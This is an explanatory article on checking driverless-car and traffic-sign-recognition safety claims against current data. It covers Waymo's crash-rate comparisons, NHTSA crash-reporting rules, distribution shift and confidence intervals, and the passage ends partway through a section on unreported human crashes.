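# Checking AI safety claims against current real-world data, from driverless cars to traffic-sign recognition

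## What a safety claim asserts and how it goes out of date

A safety claim states that a particular AI system causes harm or makes errors at or below a given rate, under given conditions and over a given period. Regulators, companies and the public use such claims to judge whether a system should stay in service. They do so some time after the events the claims are based on, and roads, software, reporting rules and human driving can all change in between. Driverless cars and traffic-sign recognition both show the problem well because people can count crashes and misread signs.

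A driverless car runs on an automated driving system (ADS), which does all the driving within its permitted conditions without human supervision. Level 2 driver assistance also steers and controls speed, but a human driver must watch the road and stay ready to take over. The level numbers come from SAE International, an engineering body, and driverless taxis are Level 4. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by car insurers, names General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise as Level 2 systems in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It adds that these systems carry their own risks because supervising a machine is monotonous and many drivers trust it too much. A good crash record for one kind of system is therefore weak evidence about the safety of the other.

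Both kinds have an operating domain, meaning the roads, places, weather and times in which the system is designed to work. The industry calls this the operational design domain.

### The parts of a claim

On September 24, 2026, the driverless-taxi company Waymo announced that, based on data through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. Checking that claim requires seven pieces of information.

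| Part of the claim | Waymo's 82% |
|---|---|
| System and version | The "Waymo Driver", all software and hardware releases pooled |
| Operating domain | Surface streets, without freeways, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta |
| Outcome | A crash with a reported injury to any road user, whoever was at fault |
| Period | Probably September 2020 to June 2026 |
| Exposure (the activity in which harm could have occurred) | 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the car |
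| Comparison | Human drivers in the same areas: 3.77 such crashes per million miles, against Waymo's 0.67 |
| Uncertainty | A 95% confidence interval for chance variation in the crash counts |

The start date is a guess based on the file names in the September 2025 release notes of Waymo (2025), which start at "202009". The system entry covers several generations of the system. Waymo explains on its safety page that most of its analysis uses every rider-only mile to date, because smaller subsets contain too few crashes for firm statistics. That is a fair reason, but it means that the 82% is an average over those generations and doesn't show how the software now on the road performs.

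The size of the reduction depends heavily on which outcome is counted. Over the same miles, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind the IIHS article, covered an earlier period and found 68% fewer crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. All three numbers can be right because they support different claims.

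The human crash rate in the comparison may be older than Waymo's own. Waymo describes calculating the human rate from police reports, correcting for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police, and giving more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. File names in the 2025 release carry the label "2022benchmark", which suggests that the rate reflects human driving in 2022. But in its release of June 2026, Waymo (2026) described the comparison as one with human drivers "in the same areas over the same period", which doesn't obviously fit with that label. If the 2022 label still applies, the human data end about three and a half years before the Waymo data.

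The published confidence interval also leaves out some error in the 3.77, and the size of that error is unknown. Waymo says that an interval for the underreporting correction is hard to compute and that underreporting may differ from city to city.

A claim's data cut-off is the date of the last event in the analysis, here the end of June 2026. Its data age is the time between that date and when someone reads or relies on the claim. On the day of Waymo's announcement, the data age was 86 days. During those 86 days, Waymo opened its service to everyone in Dallas and Houston, but the 82% figure includes no miles from either city.

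A sign-reading claim has the same parts. A car maker might test its sign reader on 10,000 photographs from 2024 and announce that it gets 98.5% of speed limits right. The exposure is the number of signs, and the outcome is a wrong reading. To count the wrong readings, the car maker also needs a label for each photograph, which is the correct answer established independently of the system.

### Four ways a true claim loses its support

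A correct count of crashes up to June 2026 will stay correct whatever happens later, but inferring from it that a system is safe now can be wrong. Waymo makes this kind of inference when it writes that its system "is already making roads safer in the places where we currently operate".

The world may change around an unchanged system. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* mentions a Waymo recall in 2026 after several taxis drove into flooded streets. A pooled crash record contains few cases from rare conditions. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed, two happened on a wet surface, so that record would be little help in judging the cars' safety in a much wetter season. Similarly, the imaginary sign reader's 98.5% came from photographs of metal plates, so it may no longer apply if a city replaces them with electronic signs, which flicker on camera.

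A safety claim can also go out of date when the system changes. In July 2026 Waymo reported that it was adapting its sixth-generation driving system to a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, still with a specialist on board. If those cars go on to carry riders without a specialist, people will judge them by a crash record that other vehicles built up. Waymo has two replies. The first is that it tests each new configuration against acceptance criteria before release, which is real evidence, though of a different kind from a crash count. The second is that its results have been consistent. It reported 82% for data through March 2026 and again for data through June, and had already argued in its June release that performance held up although the operating environment "changed substantially". This second reply is weaker than it sounds, because the June 2026 total still includes the more than 220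 million miles driven by the end of March, so poor results from April to June would have changed the percentage only slightly. Similarly, when engineers retrain a sign reader to recognise a new type of sign, it can get slightly worse at recognising the old ones without anyone noticing.

A claim can also lose its support when its data feed changes, even if the cars and roads do not. A data feed is any source that someone updates repeatedly, such as a crash file or a map. Waymo's crash counts come from reports under the Standing General Order, a US federal order that requires companies to report certain crashes. Until June 2025, companies had to report crashes with any property damage. From June 16, an amendment exempted many injury-free crashes with damage of $1,000 or less, but companies must still report them if only one vehicle was involved or the automated car was the striking vehicle.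 No crash file for human drivers has a rule that treats crashes so unevenly, so Waymo ended its comparison with human drivers for crashes with any property damage. It kept the injury comparison because companies must still report every injury crash. Someone who only counted reports before and after that date could mistake the rule change for an improvement in driving.

In traffic-sign recognition, the unreliable data source is likely to be a map. Suppose the car maker estimates errors by checking each sign reading against a digital map of speed limits, and the map supplier stops updating some districts. The number of disagreements will rise, partly because the map is out of date.

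Finally, the benchmark used for comparison may change. In October 2024 Waymo raised its human benchmark for injury crashes from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles, to account for taxis spending more time in dense districts, where people crash more. The adjustment was sensible, and it answered a question that outside researchers had put to the company. But it also makes the cars look safer when their crash rate hasn't changed. A fleet with one injury crash per million miles would go from 66% fewer injury crashes than humans to 74% fewer.

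Human crash rates can also jump because of errors or changes in the data. In the figures that Teoh and colleagues used, the human crash rate in Phoenix rose from 4.56 to 5.55 per million miles between 2023 and 2024, because the official mileage fell by almost a fifth while the number of crashes fell only slightly. The researchers suspect a data error or a change in state reporting. Their overall result barely depends on the jump, but a claim about Phoenix in 2024 alone would depend on it. Similarly, a claim that a sign reader is "more accurate than the map" can become false if the map supplier moves from yearly to weekly updates, even if the sign reader misreads no more signs than before.

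### Distribution shift: three kinds, one sign

Statisticians have a more exact way to describe a changed world. A distribution shift is a difference between the cases on which someone tested a system and the cases that it now meets. Write *x* for the camera image, *y* for the label (here, the top speed that the law allows on that road, in miles per hour) and *f*(*x*) for the system's answer. Then P(*x*) is how often each image turns up, P(*y*) is how common each answer is, and P(*y*|*x*) is the probability that *y* is the right answer given image *x*. The error rate is

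$$\text{error} = \sum_x P(x) \sum_y P(y \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[f(x) \neq y]$$

where the last term is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The formula shows how the error rate can rise while *f*, the system itself, stays fixed: the probabilities around it move.

Take a round sign with a black 30 inside a red ring, in a country that posts its limits in miles per hour.

Over ten summers, the sun bleaches the red ring on a 30 speed-limit sign to pale pink. The camera now captures images that were rare in the test, so P(*x*) has changed, but the correct label for each image is still 30, so P(*y*|*x*) has not. This change in inputs is called covariate shift. It lowers the system's accuracy only if the system reads faded signs less well than fresh ones.

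If the paint stays fresh but the authorities cut the limit to 30 on thousands of streets, 30 signs look the same as before but become much more common. P(*y*), how common each answer is, has changed, while P(*x*|*y*), the appearance of the signs for a given limit, has not. This is called label shift. Suppose the system misreads 6% of 30 signs and 1% of all others. When 30s make up a tenth of the signs, the overall error rate is 0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.5%, which matches the car maker's figure of 98.5% correct. When they make up half, the error rate more than doubles to 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 1% = 3.5%, even though the software and the kinds of sign are the same.

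(There is a wrinkle here. More 30 signs also means more images of 30 signs, so P(*x*) moves as well, and a blurred image that could be a 30 or a 50 is now more likely to be a 30, so P(*y*|*x*) moves a bit too. What defines label shift is the part that stays constant, the look of each sign.)

In the third case, the country goes metric. The same 30 in the same red ring now allows 30 kilometres per hour, about 19 miles per hour. The image may be identical, but the right answer has changed, and so has P(*y*|*x*). This is called concept shift. A system that still answers "30 miles per hour" would let the car go 11 miles per hour over the limit. Comparing old images with new ones can reveal the faded paint, but somebody has to supply fresh labels to reveal this change, because the images are the same.

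Waymo's benchmark adjustment of October 2024 in effect corrected for a difference in P(*x*), because human drivers and Waymo's taxis drove in different parts of each city.

### How a claim loses its date in retelling

A claim can also go out of date as people repeat it without stating the period it covers. For example, the IIHS study that Teoh and colleagues released in July 2026 used crash data from July 2021 to December 2024, so its newest data were already almost 19 months old. The study covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. By June 2026 the company had reported 271 million, so roughly four fifths of its mileage came after the study's cut-off.

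The study gives its dates clearly, but the wording is already looser in its abstract, which concludes that "Waymo's current L4 vehicles" crash less than human drivers, and in its discussion, which ties the 68% to the company's "current state of technology and current locations". The word "current" was partly justified, because 80% of the Waymo miles in the study come from 2024, the latest year in its data, but 2024 was no longer current in July 2026. IIHS then reported the result under a present-tense headline, with the years 2021 to 2024 well down in the text.

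Engadget's article, which cites a TechCrunch report of September 2026, goes further and gives the institute's finding as "roughly 65 percent fewer car crashes than human drivers last year". Last year would be 2025, but the study contains no crashes from 2025. The article also changes the percentage from 68 to 65 and omits the restriction to crashes that people would normally report to the police. The wrong date is the worse mistake because it makes the data seem a full year newer and presents a result pooled over three and a half years as an annual figure, which a reader might compare with next year's to look for a trend. The same paragraph of the article gives Waymo's own figure for serious injuries, 94%, without stating the period it covers. That figure matches the release with data through March 2026; the release with data through June has 95%.

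## Where the crash and mileage figures come from

Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles combines data from two sources. The crash count comes from reports that Waymo must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, under the Standing General Order. The mileage, which the order doesn't require Waymo to report, comes from a spreadsheet that Waymo publishes itself.

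### One crash, from the road to the public file

NHTSA first issued the order in 2021 and has amended it three times. It applies only to companies that the agency names and serves with it. These are carmakers, suppliers of driving systems and operators of automated fleets. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) put their number at 106. A new company doesn't have to file reports until the agency adds it to the list, and private owners and independent dealers never have to.

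Suppose that on Saturday, March 28, 2026, a driverless taxi brakes for a cyclist, the car behind hits it, and an ambulance takes the taxi's passenger to hospital. The taxi transmits its sensor data, so the company knows about the crash within seconds.

A company reporting a crash first has to establish whether the driving system was engaged. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) counts the system as engaged if it was on at any moment from 30 seconds before the crash began until the crash ended, or if someone tried and failed to switch it on in that time. Without the 30 seconds, a crash would not count against a system that handed control back to a human one second before impact. The definition of a crash is also broad. If a driverless taxi brakes so hard that another car swerves into a lamp post, the taxi is "involved" even though it touched nothing.

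What happened in the crash then decides whether the company must report it, and by when.

| Most serious result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a person taken to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Within five days | No report |
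| Damage of more than $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, where the automated car struck something or was the only vehicle | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, where another vehicle struck the automated car | No report | No report |

The injury, airbag deployment or tow may involve any vehicle in the crash. Because the passenger went to hospital, the company's report is due on Thursday, April 2, five calendar days after it received notice of the crash. If the only result had been $3,000 of damage, the report would have been due on April 15. A company that learns of such a crash on the first day of a month has about six weeks to report it.

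Both deadlines start when a company receives notice of the crash, which means any information about it from any source. The company must file even if it has not verified that information, so first reports can be incomplete. If the company learns on April 20 that the passenger's injury was worse than it had thought, it must file an updated report by May 15. NHTSA expects updates to about 4% of the five-day reports on automated driving systems and 9% of those on Level 2 systems. An update keeps the original report number but gets a new version number, so anyone who counts each row in the public file as a separate crash will count some crashes twice.

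NHTSA posts the reports as spreadsheets, which give the month and year of each crash but not the day, and aims to update them monthly. In late June 2026, the files on its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, ran through May 15, about six weeks earlier. Waymo then needs more time to process them. For its figures through June 2025, it used the federal files of August 15 and published the result on September 16, 78 days after the period ended. The 86-day gap before its September 2026 announcement is consistent with that schedule.

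### An order for finding defects

The order is an early-warning system. NHTSA's staff read the reports and pick out crashes that deserve a closer look. They can then inspect the vehicle, demand more information from the company or open a defect investigation, which may lead to a recall. A single unusual crash can be more useful for this work than a hundred ordinary ones, and the staff don't need to know how far the fleet drove.

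Calculating a crash rate requires the number of vehicles or the miles they drive, but companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they have built, how many they operate or how many miles those vehicles cover. Reporting rules also affect the raw counts. NHTSA expects about 5,425 initial reports a year on automated driving systems and 3,704 on Level 2 systems, although carmakers have put Level 2 systems into millions of vehicles and driverless taxis are still rare. Automated driving systems have more kinds of reportable crash, and their operators usually learn of every one, while a carmaker may never hear that a privately owned car crashed with its Level 2 system on. The two totals therefore don't show which type of system is safer.

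Commenters asked NHTSA in 2026 to collect mileage. The agency declined in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), saying that mileage would change the program's focus and add to the burden on companies. It can still ask for mileage when it investigates a particular case. The argument about burden is somewhat convincing for Level 2 systems, since a carmaker with a poor data link may not know how many miles its customers drive with the system on. It is hard to believe for a taxi operator that already knows where its cars are all day. Reporting a monthly total per city would be little work compared with the two hours that NHTSA allows for each crash report.

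If Waymo leaves a crash out of its federal reports, it risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The federal reporting order sets no penalty for a wrong mileage figure because it doesn't collect mileage. Yet an error in the mileage affects every crash rate. If the mileage were 10% too high, each rate would come out about 9% too low. This is a good reason to look for a second source for Waymo's mileage, though not a reason to suspect the company's figure.

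### What changed on June 16, 2025

The third amendment's $1,000 damage threshold removed the last row of the table above from the federal file. That row covers low-damage crashes in which another vehicle hits the automated car. NHTSA wanted to filter out the many reports of stationary cars being struck, because its investigators had seldom found anything to act on in such minor collisions.

For example, a hypothetical fleet has 100 crashes in a quarter that damage property but hurt nobody. In 40 of them, the damage exceeds $1,000. In 15 of the other 60, the automated car hits something or crashes alone, and in the remaining 45 someone else hits it. The company reports all 100 under the old rule but only 55 under the new one (the 40 and the 15), so the count falls by 45% with no change in how the cars drive.

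No fixed correction can account for the missing crashes, because their share depends on where the cars drive. A fleet that often queues at city traffic lights gets bumped from behind more than one on open suburban roads, so more of its crashes go unreported. Companies also have to estimate whether damage will exceed $1,000, and two companies may judge the same dented bumper differently. Waymo last published a comparison with human drivers for crashes with any property damage in the release with data through June 2025. The new rule already applied to the final 15 days of that period.

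Losing this comparison matters less than it seems, because it was already a poor one. Waymo had described the human benchmark for these crashes as its least trustworthy, because many minor crashes go unreported. Three months earlier, it had also removed comparisons based on police-reported crashes from its website, partly because California's police records miss many crashes that only damage property.

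A narrower series of crash reports continues past June 16, 2025. Crashes in which the automated car struck another vehicle or an object, or was the only vehicle involved, were reportable at any level of damage before that date and still are. No human benchmark matches them, but an auditor can track them over time within one fleet if the mileage is available. They are also the minor crashes most likely to reveal a fault in the driving system.

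The amendment also changed how the form records airbag deployments. The old form had separate fields for the automated vehicle and the vehicle it collided with, while the new form has a single field for any airbag. Combining the two old fields gives a count of crashes with an airbag deployment in either vehicle that is comparable before and after the change. For crashes reported on the new form, identifying which vehicle's airbags deployed requires other evidence, such as the narrative or video.

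The old form's injury options were fatality, serious injury, moderate injury, minor injury and no reported injury. The new form splits each of the first four into "with hospitalization" and "without hospitalization", which makes nine categories. Emergency treatment counts as hospitalization, so the label doesn't mean that someone stayed overnight. Merging the pairs restores the old scale. Under both forms, Waymo counts a crash as an injury crash if the report has any entry other than "No Injuries Reported", and it also counts cases marked "Unknown" if the narrative or other case material mentions an injury.

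The new form no longer has fields for the address and zip code of the crash, which Waymo had been publishing in its own crash file. Outsiders need a location to compare a crash with the human crash rate in the same district. The form also no longer has a field for a police investigation. Waymo says it can still identify crashes with a police report because it also uses internal records, but outsiders can't check those records.

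The September 2025 version of NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* described its field definitions as reflecting the second amended order, but the accompanying data files already used the fields of the third. NHTSA had corrected the mismatch by June 2026.

### How well the injury series held up

Waymo expected the change not to affect its injury and airbag comparisons, because those crashes must still be reported. This is right for airbags, since any deployment in any vehicle triggers a five-day report, but only nearly right for injuries. NHTSA requires a five-day report if someone goes to hospital and a monthly report if there is enough property damage. Suppose a driver bumps into a waiting taxi, causing $700 of damage and leaving the passenger with a sore neck that needs no hospital visit. Neither requirement covers that crash, though it would have been reportable before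 June 2025 and would count as an injury crash in Waymo's comparison.

A second gap is that the data can miss injuries that emerge later. Companies must update their reports only for crashes first reported on the five-day track. If a company reports a crash as damage only and a passenger complains of a minor injury two months later, the order doesn't require the company to amend its monthly report unless the new information brings the crash under the five-day rule.

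Both gaps probably matter little, because a collision that hurts someone will usually do more than $1,000 of damage, particularly to a car covered in sensors, and companies may report more than they must. But both gaps lower the count of injury crashes, which makes the automated cars look safer, and both affect minor injuries in low-speed collisions, which are common in city traffic. The injury series remains usable across June 2025, with a small doubt about the most minor injuries. The gaps don't affect the airbag series, and they should rarely affect serious injuries, which almost always involve a trip to hospital. An auditor who finds that injury crashes fell after the amendment should therefore check whether airbag crashes fell too.

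The end of empty monthly reports may cause more trouble for smaller fleets. Earlier versions of the order required a company with nothing to report to file a report saying so, but now it files nothing. A month without reports may mean that the fleet had no reportable crash, that the company had parked its cars, or that someone missed a deadline, and the public file looks the same in each case.

### The 2026 renewal

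US agencies need permission from the Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, before they collect this kind of information from companies. The office last gave permission for the order in March 2023, for three years. On March 4, 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on renewing it for another three years. It received fourteen comments, four from one person. Most supported renewal but asked for changes. In a draft of its comment, AAMVA, the association of state and provincial motor vehicle administrators, called the order the only mechanism of its kind in operation.

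Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit that tests products, also supported renewal. Its main complaint was that carmakers have to report only the crashes they learn of. A carmaker that collects no crash data from its vehicles may have nothing to report, even if it collects plenty of other data. Consumer Reports cited a federal investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's Level 2 system, BlueCruise. Ford had data links for evaluating the system, but hadn't designed them to transmit crash data. Ford learned of a death in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of one in Philadelphia a month later, when investigators contacted it. Consumer Reports wants any carmaker that is technically able to monitor its vehicles to be required to find and report their crashes.

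NHTSA replied to such concerns by pointing out that its definition of notice covers information from any source, in any form. Ford's social media post is an example. But this doesn't answer the objection, because a company can only receive notice of what somebody tells it or what it has chosen to record. The agency warns on its own web page that the files may lack some crashes for this reason.

Consumer Reports also objected that companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the narrative, the version of the driving system, and whether the vehicle was inside its operating domain. Any safety claim is about a particular system version and operating domain, so a reader who can't see those two fields can't tell which claim a crash counts against.

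The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members include most large carmakers and some developers of driverless cars, objected to continuing the order in its current form. It wanted NHTSA to drop Level 2 systems from the order, stop requiring reports of damage below $1,000, and shorten the 30-second window to five seconds. Its best argument was about scale, since by its count about half of new vehicles in the 2025 model year were available with a Level 2 system that steers while the driver's hands stay on the wheel. Companies must examine every crash they hear of to see whether they must report it, so the number of reports understates the work. The alliance thinks a duty covering so much of the market should come from a formal rule, after public consultation, rather than an order.

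It also argued that the data are of limited use because nobody has adjusted them for the number of vehicles or miles driven. That is correct, and NHTSA says much the same, but it is a weak reason to collect less data, because collecting mileage would also solve the problem. Dropping Level 2 systems would also remove reports that, according to NHTSA, have informed numerous investigations.

On May 26, 2026, NHTSA announced that it would keep the order unchanged and submit the renewal to the budget office, which makes the final decision. NHTSA kept the 30-second window partly because changing it would make new reports harder to compare with old ones. That reason is sound, but the damage threshold the agency had introduced eleven months earlier created the same problem.

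The third amended order runs for three years from April 24, 2025, so the reporting duty ends in April 2028 unless NHTSA extends or replaces it. The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. It is also preparing a separate rule, listed by the Office of Management and Budget, that would identify measures for predicting and tracking the safety of automated driving systems. A crash-rate series that continues into 2028 may therefore have another break in it.

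### State reports and a European contrast

State reports could supply the second source that the federal file lacks, but their future is uncertain. The carmakers' alliance wants a national data collection program and a bar on states and cities running their own. NHTSA has said it wants consistent federal requirements to replace requirements that vary by state.

California has the best-known state system. Its Department of Motor Vehicles began formally rewriting its rules in April 2025, but the older rules produced about a decade of public files. Under those rules, companies testing automated cars had to report within ten days any collision that caused injury, death or property damage, even if the damage was under $1,000. They also had to report their test miles and disengagements each year. A disengagement is a switch from automated to human control during a test because the technology failed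 or the test driver had to take over for safety.

Ranking companies by miles per disengagement, as journalists often did, is a poor way to tell whose system is better. A company that records ten disengagements in 10,000 miles in the centre of San Francisco may have a better system than one that records a single disengagement in 10,000 miles on quiet suburban roads. Companies also differ in which takeovers they consider necessary for safety. Worse, a company can improve its score by telling its test drivers to wait longer before they intervene, which makes testing more dangerous. Driverless taxis have no test driver to take over, so the measure is least useful for the cars that now carry the public. The reports are more useful for their mileage, or for following one company's testing over time, as long as its routes and instructions to drivers stay much the same.

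Outside the United States, UN Regulation 171 sets a comparable duty for driver assistance systems. According to the passage that the Alliance for Automotive Innovation quotes, a manufacturer must notify the authority that approved the vehicle type "as soon as practical" of any safety-critical occurrence it becomes aware of, if the system was on at the time or within the previous five seconds. Like the US order, the duty depends on what the manufacturer learns. The US order has a longer window, so it still requires a report if a driver takes control 12 seconds before a fatal crash, whereas the UN rule does not. If NHTSA had adopted the five-second window, as the alliance asked, the number of reported Level 2 crashes would have fallen again even if the number of actual crashes had stayed the same.

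## Computing a crash rate and choosing the human comparison

Waymo's crash rate is the crash count from the federal file divided by the mileage total from Waymo's spreadsheet. Finding a suitable human rate takes far more work, and people who accept all of Waymo's numbers still disagree about which human drivers to compare its cars with.

### From a crash count to "82% fewer"

If a fleet has *c* crashes of some kind in *m* million miles, its rate in incidents per million miles (IPMM) is

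$$\lambda = \frac{c}{m}$$

and its reduction against human drivers is

$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{\lambda_{\text{fleet}}}{\lambda_{\text{human}}}$$

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million miles, or about 182 crashes. Human drivers, at 3.77 per million miles, would have had about 1,023 over the same distance. The difference is the "841 fewer" on Waymo's safety page, and the 82% reduction is 1 − 0.67/3.77.

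The human rate of 3.77 is an average of five city rates, weighted by Waymo's miles in each city. The last three columns below are calculated from Waymo's published rates and mileages.

| City | Miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Waymo crashes | Expected from humans | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 52 | 180 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 55 | 553 | 90% |
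| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 58 | 167 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 11 | 68 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 7 | 56 | 87% |

(The city counts add up to 183 and not 182 because Waymo rounds its rates.)

San Francisco has a large effect on the overall reduction, which would be 73% without it, because the city accounts for 30% of the miles but 54% of the crashes expected from human drivers. Waymo's crash rate varies fairly little from city to city, while the human rate varies more than threefold. Denser streets explain some of that variation, but San Francisco's human rate is 2.7 times that of Los Angeles, in the same state. Police in the two cities may also record minor injuries differently.

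The reduction also varies by type of crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* sorted crashes into eleven types, and Waymo's safety page now uses a similar breakdown. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. Human drivers would have had 169 front-to-rear injury crashes, and Waymo had 88, nearly half of all its injury crashes. The overall percentage could hide a serious increase in one type of crash. If intersection crashes tripled from 15 to 45, the overall reduction would only fall from 82% to 79%.

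Driverless taxis also have an advantage unrelated to driving skill. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt, while a taxi on its way to the next rider is empty. Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle are also down by 82%. This is a good answer because empty seats don't affect airbag deployments.

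### How much of it could be chance

Crashes are rare and mostly independent of each other, so statisticians treat a crash count as a draw from a Poisson distribution. If a fleet would average *μ* crashes over a given distance, the probability of exactly *k* crashes is $e^{-\mu}\mu^k/k!$. The exact 95% interval contains every average that is reasonably compatible with the observed count *c*. At its lower limit, the chance of *c* or more crashes is 2.5%. At its upper limit, the chance of *c* or fewer is 2.5%. Any spreadsheet can calculate both limits from the chi-squared distribution:

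$$\lambda_{\text{low}} = \frac{\chi^2_{0.025,\;2c}}{2m} \qquad\qquad \lambda_{\text{high}} = \frac{\chi^2_{0.975,\;2c+2}}{2m}$$

The first subscript is the probability below the limit and the second is the number of degrees of freedom.

For 182 injury crashes, the interval on the count is about 157 to 210, or 0.58 to 0.78 crashes per million miles. If the human rate is exactly 3.77 per million miles, the reduction is between 79% and 85%.

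The count is much smaller for serious injuries. Waymo's 95% reduction, or "55 fewer", implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The exact interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.62 to 8.77, so the reduction could be from 85% to 99%. Even 85% is a large improvement, but adding one more crash to the count would lower the estimate to 93% and the bottom of the range to 82%. The count could rise without a new crash, because Waymo takes severity from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. Such a case could later turn out to be a serious injury.

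The percentages for single cities are even weaker evidence. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 over those miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have no such crashes over that distance about 15% of the time.

Small crash counts also make trends hard to see. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, which covered 7.14 million miles up to October 2023. That rate is based on three crashes and has an interval from 0.09 to 1.23. The rise to 0.67 since then is therefore not evidence that Waymo's driving got worse, especially since the company has also moved into busier areas and begun to count injuries of unknown severity.

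Waymo calculates its published reductions with a method that also allows for chance in the human crash count. This allowance makes almost no difference, because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities. In Waymo's example of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, adding human data beyond 100 million miles barely changed the interval. The errors that matter in the human data are errors of method, which more mileage doesn't remove.

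### Counting the same things on both sides

Official summaries usually count crashes, but a fair comparison needs the number of vehicles that crashed. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that travels 100 miles and then collides with someone else's car has the same record as those drivers. If an analyst compares that record with one crash per 200 miles, the driverless car will look twice as dangerous as the human drivers. US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles driven.

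Police don't list a car as a crashed vehicle if it was parked or made no contact. Waymo therefore leaves out crashes in which its car made no contact or was parked in a valid space. In the earlier example, where a taxi's hard braking sends another car into a lamp post, the crash goes into the federal file but not into Waymo's rate. The rule treats driverless cars and human drivers alike, but the comparison can't show whether driverless cars cause more of these no-contact crashes than human drivers do.

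A crash counts as an injury crash if anyone was hurt at any point in the sequence of events. Waymo gives the example of a rider who fell off a minibike, which then tumbled into the path of a Waymo car. The collision with the car injured nobody, but Waymo counts it as an injury crash because a database of human drivers' crashes would.

The human rate includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, because Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile, so including them would make human drivers look safer than they are on surface streets.

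### Weighting the benchmark by where the taxis drive

Waymo's October 2024 adjustment for busier districts required a human crash rate for each part of a city. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, worked out what the human crash rate would be if people drove in the same places as Waymo's cars. They divided each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and calculated a human crash rate for each one. Then they averaged those rates, weighting each cell by Waymo's mileage in it:

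$$\text{weighted benchmark} = \frac{\sum_s m_s^{W}\,\lambda_s^{H}}{\sum_s m_s^{W}}$$

Here $m_s^{W}$ is Waymo's mileage in cell *s* and $\lambda_s^{H}$ is the human crash rate there.

Suppose human drivers in a city have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If they do a quarter of their driving downtown, their citywide rate is 3. A taxi fleet that does three quarters of its driving downtown should be compared with a human rate of 5, which weights the two areas by the fleet's mileage. If the fleet has 4 crashes per million miles, its rate is a third higher than the citywide human rate but a fifth lower than the weighted one.

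Chen and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, used police records from 2022 and Waymo's first 21.9 million miles. The weighting raised the human rate for injury crashes by 38% in San Francisco, 34% in Los Angeles and 19% in Phoenix, but it made no real difference to the rate for serious injuries in Los Angeles. This is some reassurance that the method doesn't automatically favour Waymo.

Any weighted benchmark goes out of date as the service area changes. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in and around the Sunset, a neighbourhood with relatively few crashes, so the weighting lowered the human rate. As the service spread to the busy northeast of the city, the weighting began to raise it. Around Phoenix, an early fleet of Chrysler Pacificas operated only in the suburb of Chandler, where the weighted rate for police-reported crashes was 1% above the county average.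 For the Jaguars that followed, which also serve downtown Phoenix, the weighted rate was 14% above the average.

Waymo publishes its mileage by cell up to June 2026, so the weights are recent even if the human crash rates are not.

The method can't remove every difference. A cell may contain both a dangerous main road and quiet side streets, and gaps in the federal traffic data on local roads could make a cell's crash rate too high or too low. The method also doesn't correct for weather. Waymo's cars stop operating in very heavy rain or fog, while some people keep driving, although such weather is uncommon in the areas Chen and colleagues studied.

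Waymo's published benchmark doesn't account for the time of day either. In San Francisco, Waymo drove 40% of its miles between 6:30 pm and 3 am, compared with 24% for human drivers, and crash rates are higher in those hours. Chen and colleagues found that weighting by time alone raised the human rate for injury crashes there by 5%, although they had to use traffic data from 2016. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, weighted the human rate by both place and time, using newer data from the traffic company Inrix. It found that Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles, with an interval from 77% to 88%. Leaving out the time of day therefore doesn't seem to exaggerate Waymo's safety advantage.

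### Crashes that people never report

The largest adjustment corrects for the 32% of human injury crashes that, by NHTSA's estimate, are not reported to police. If police records contain only 68% of injury crashes, an analyst has to divide the recorded rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%.

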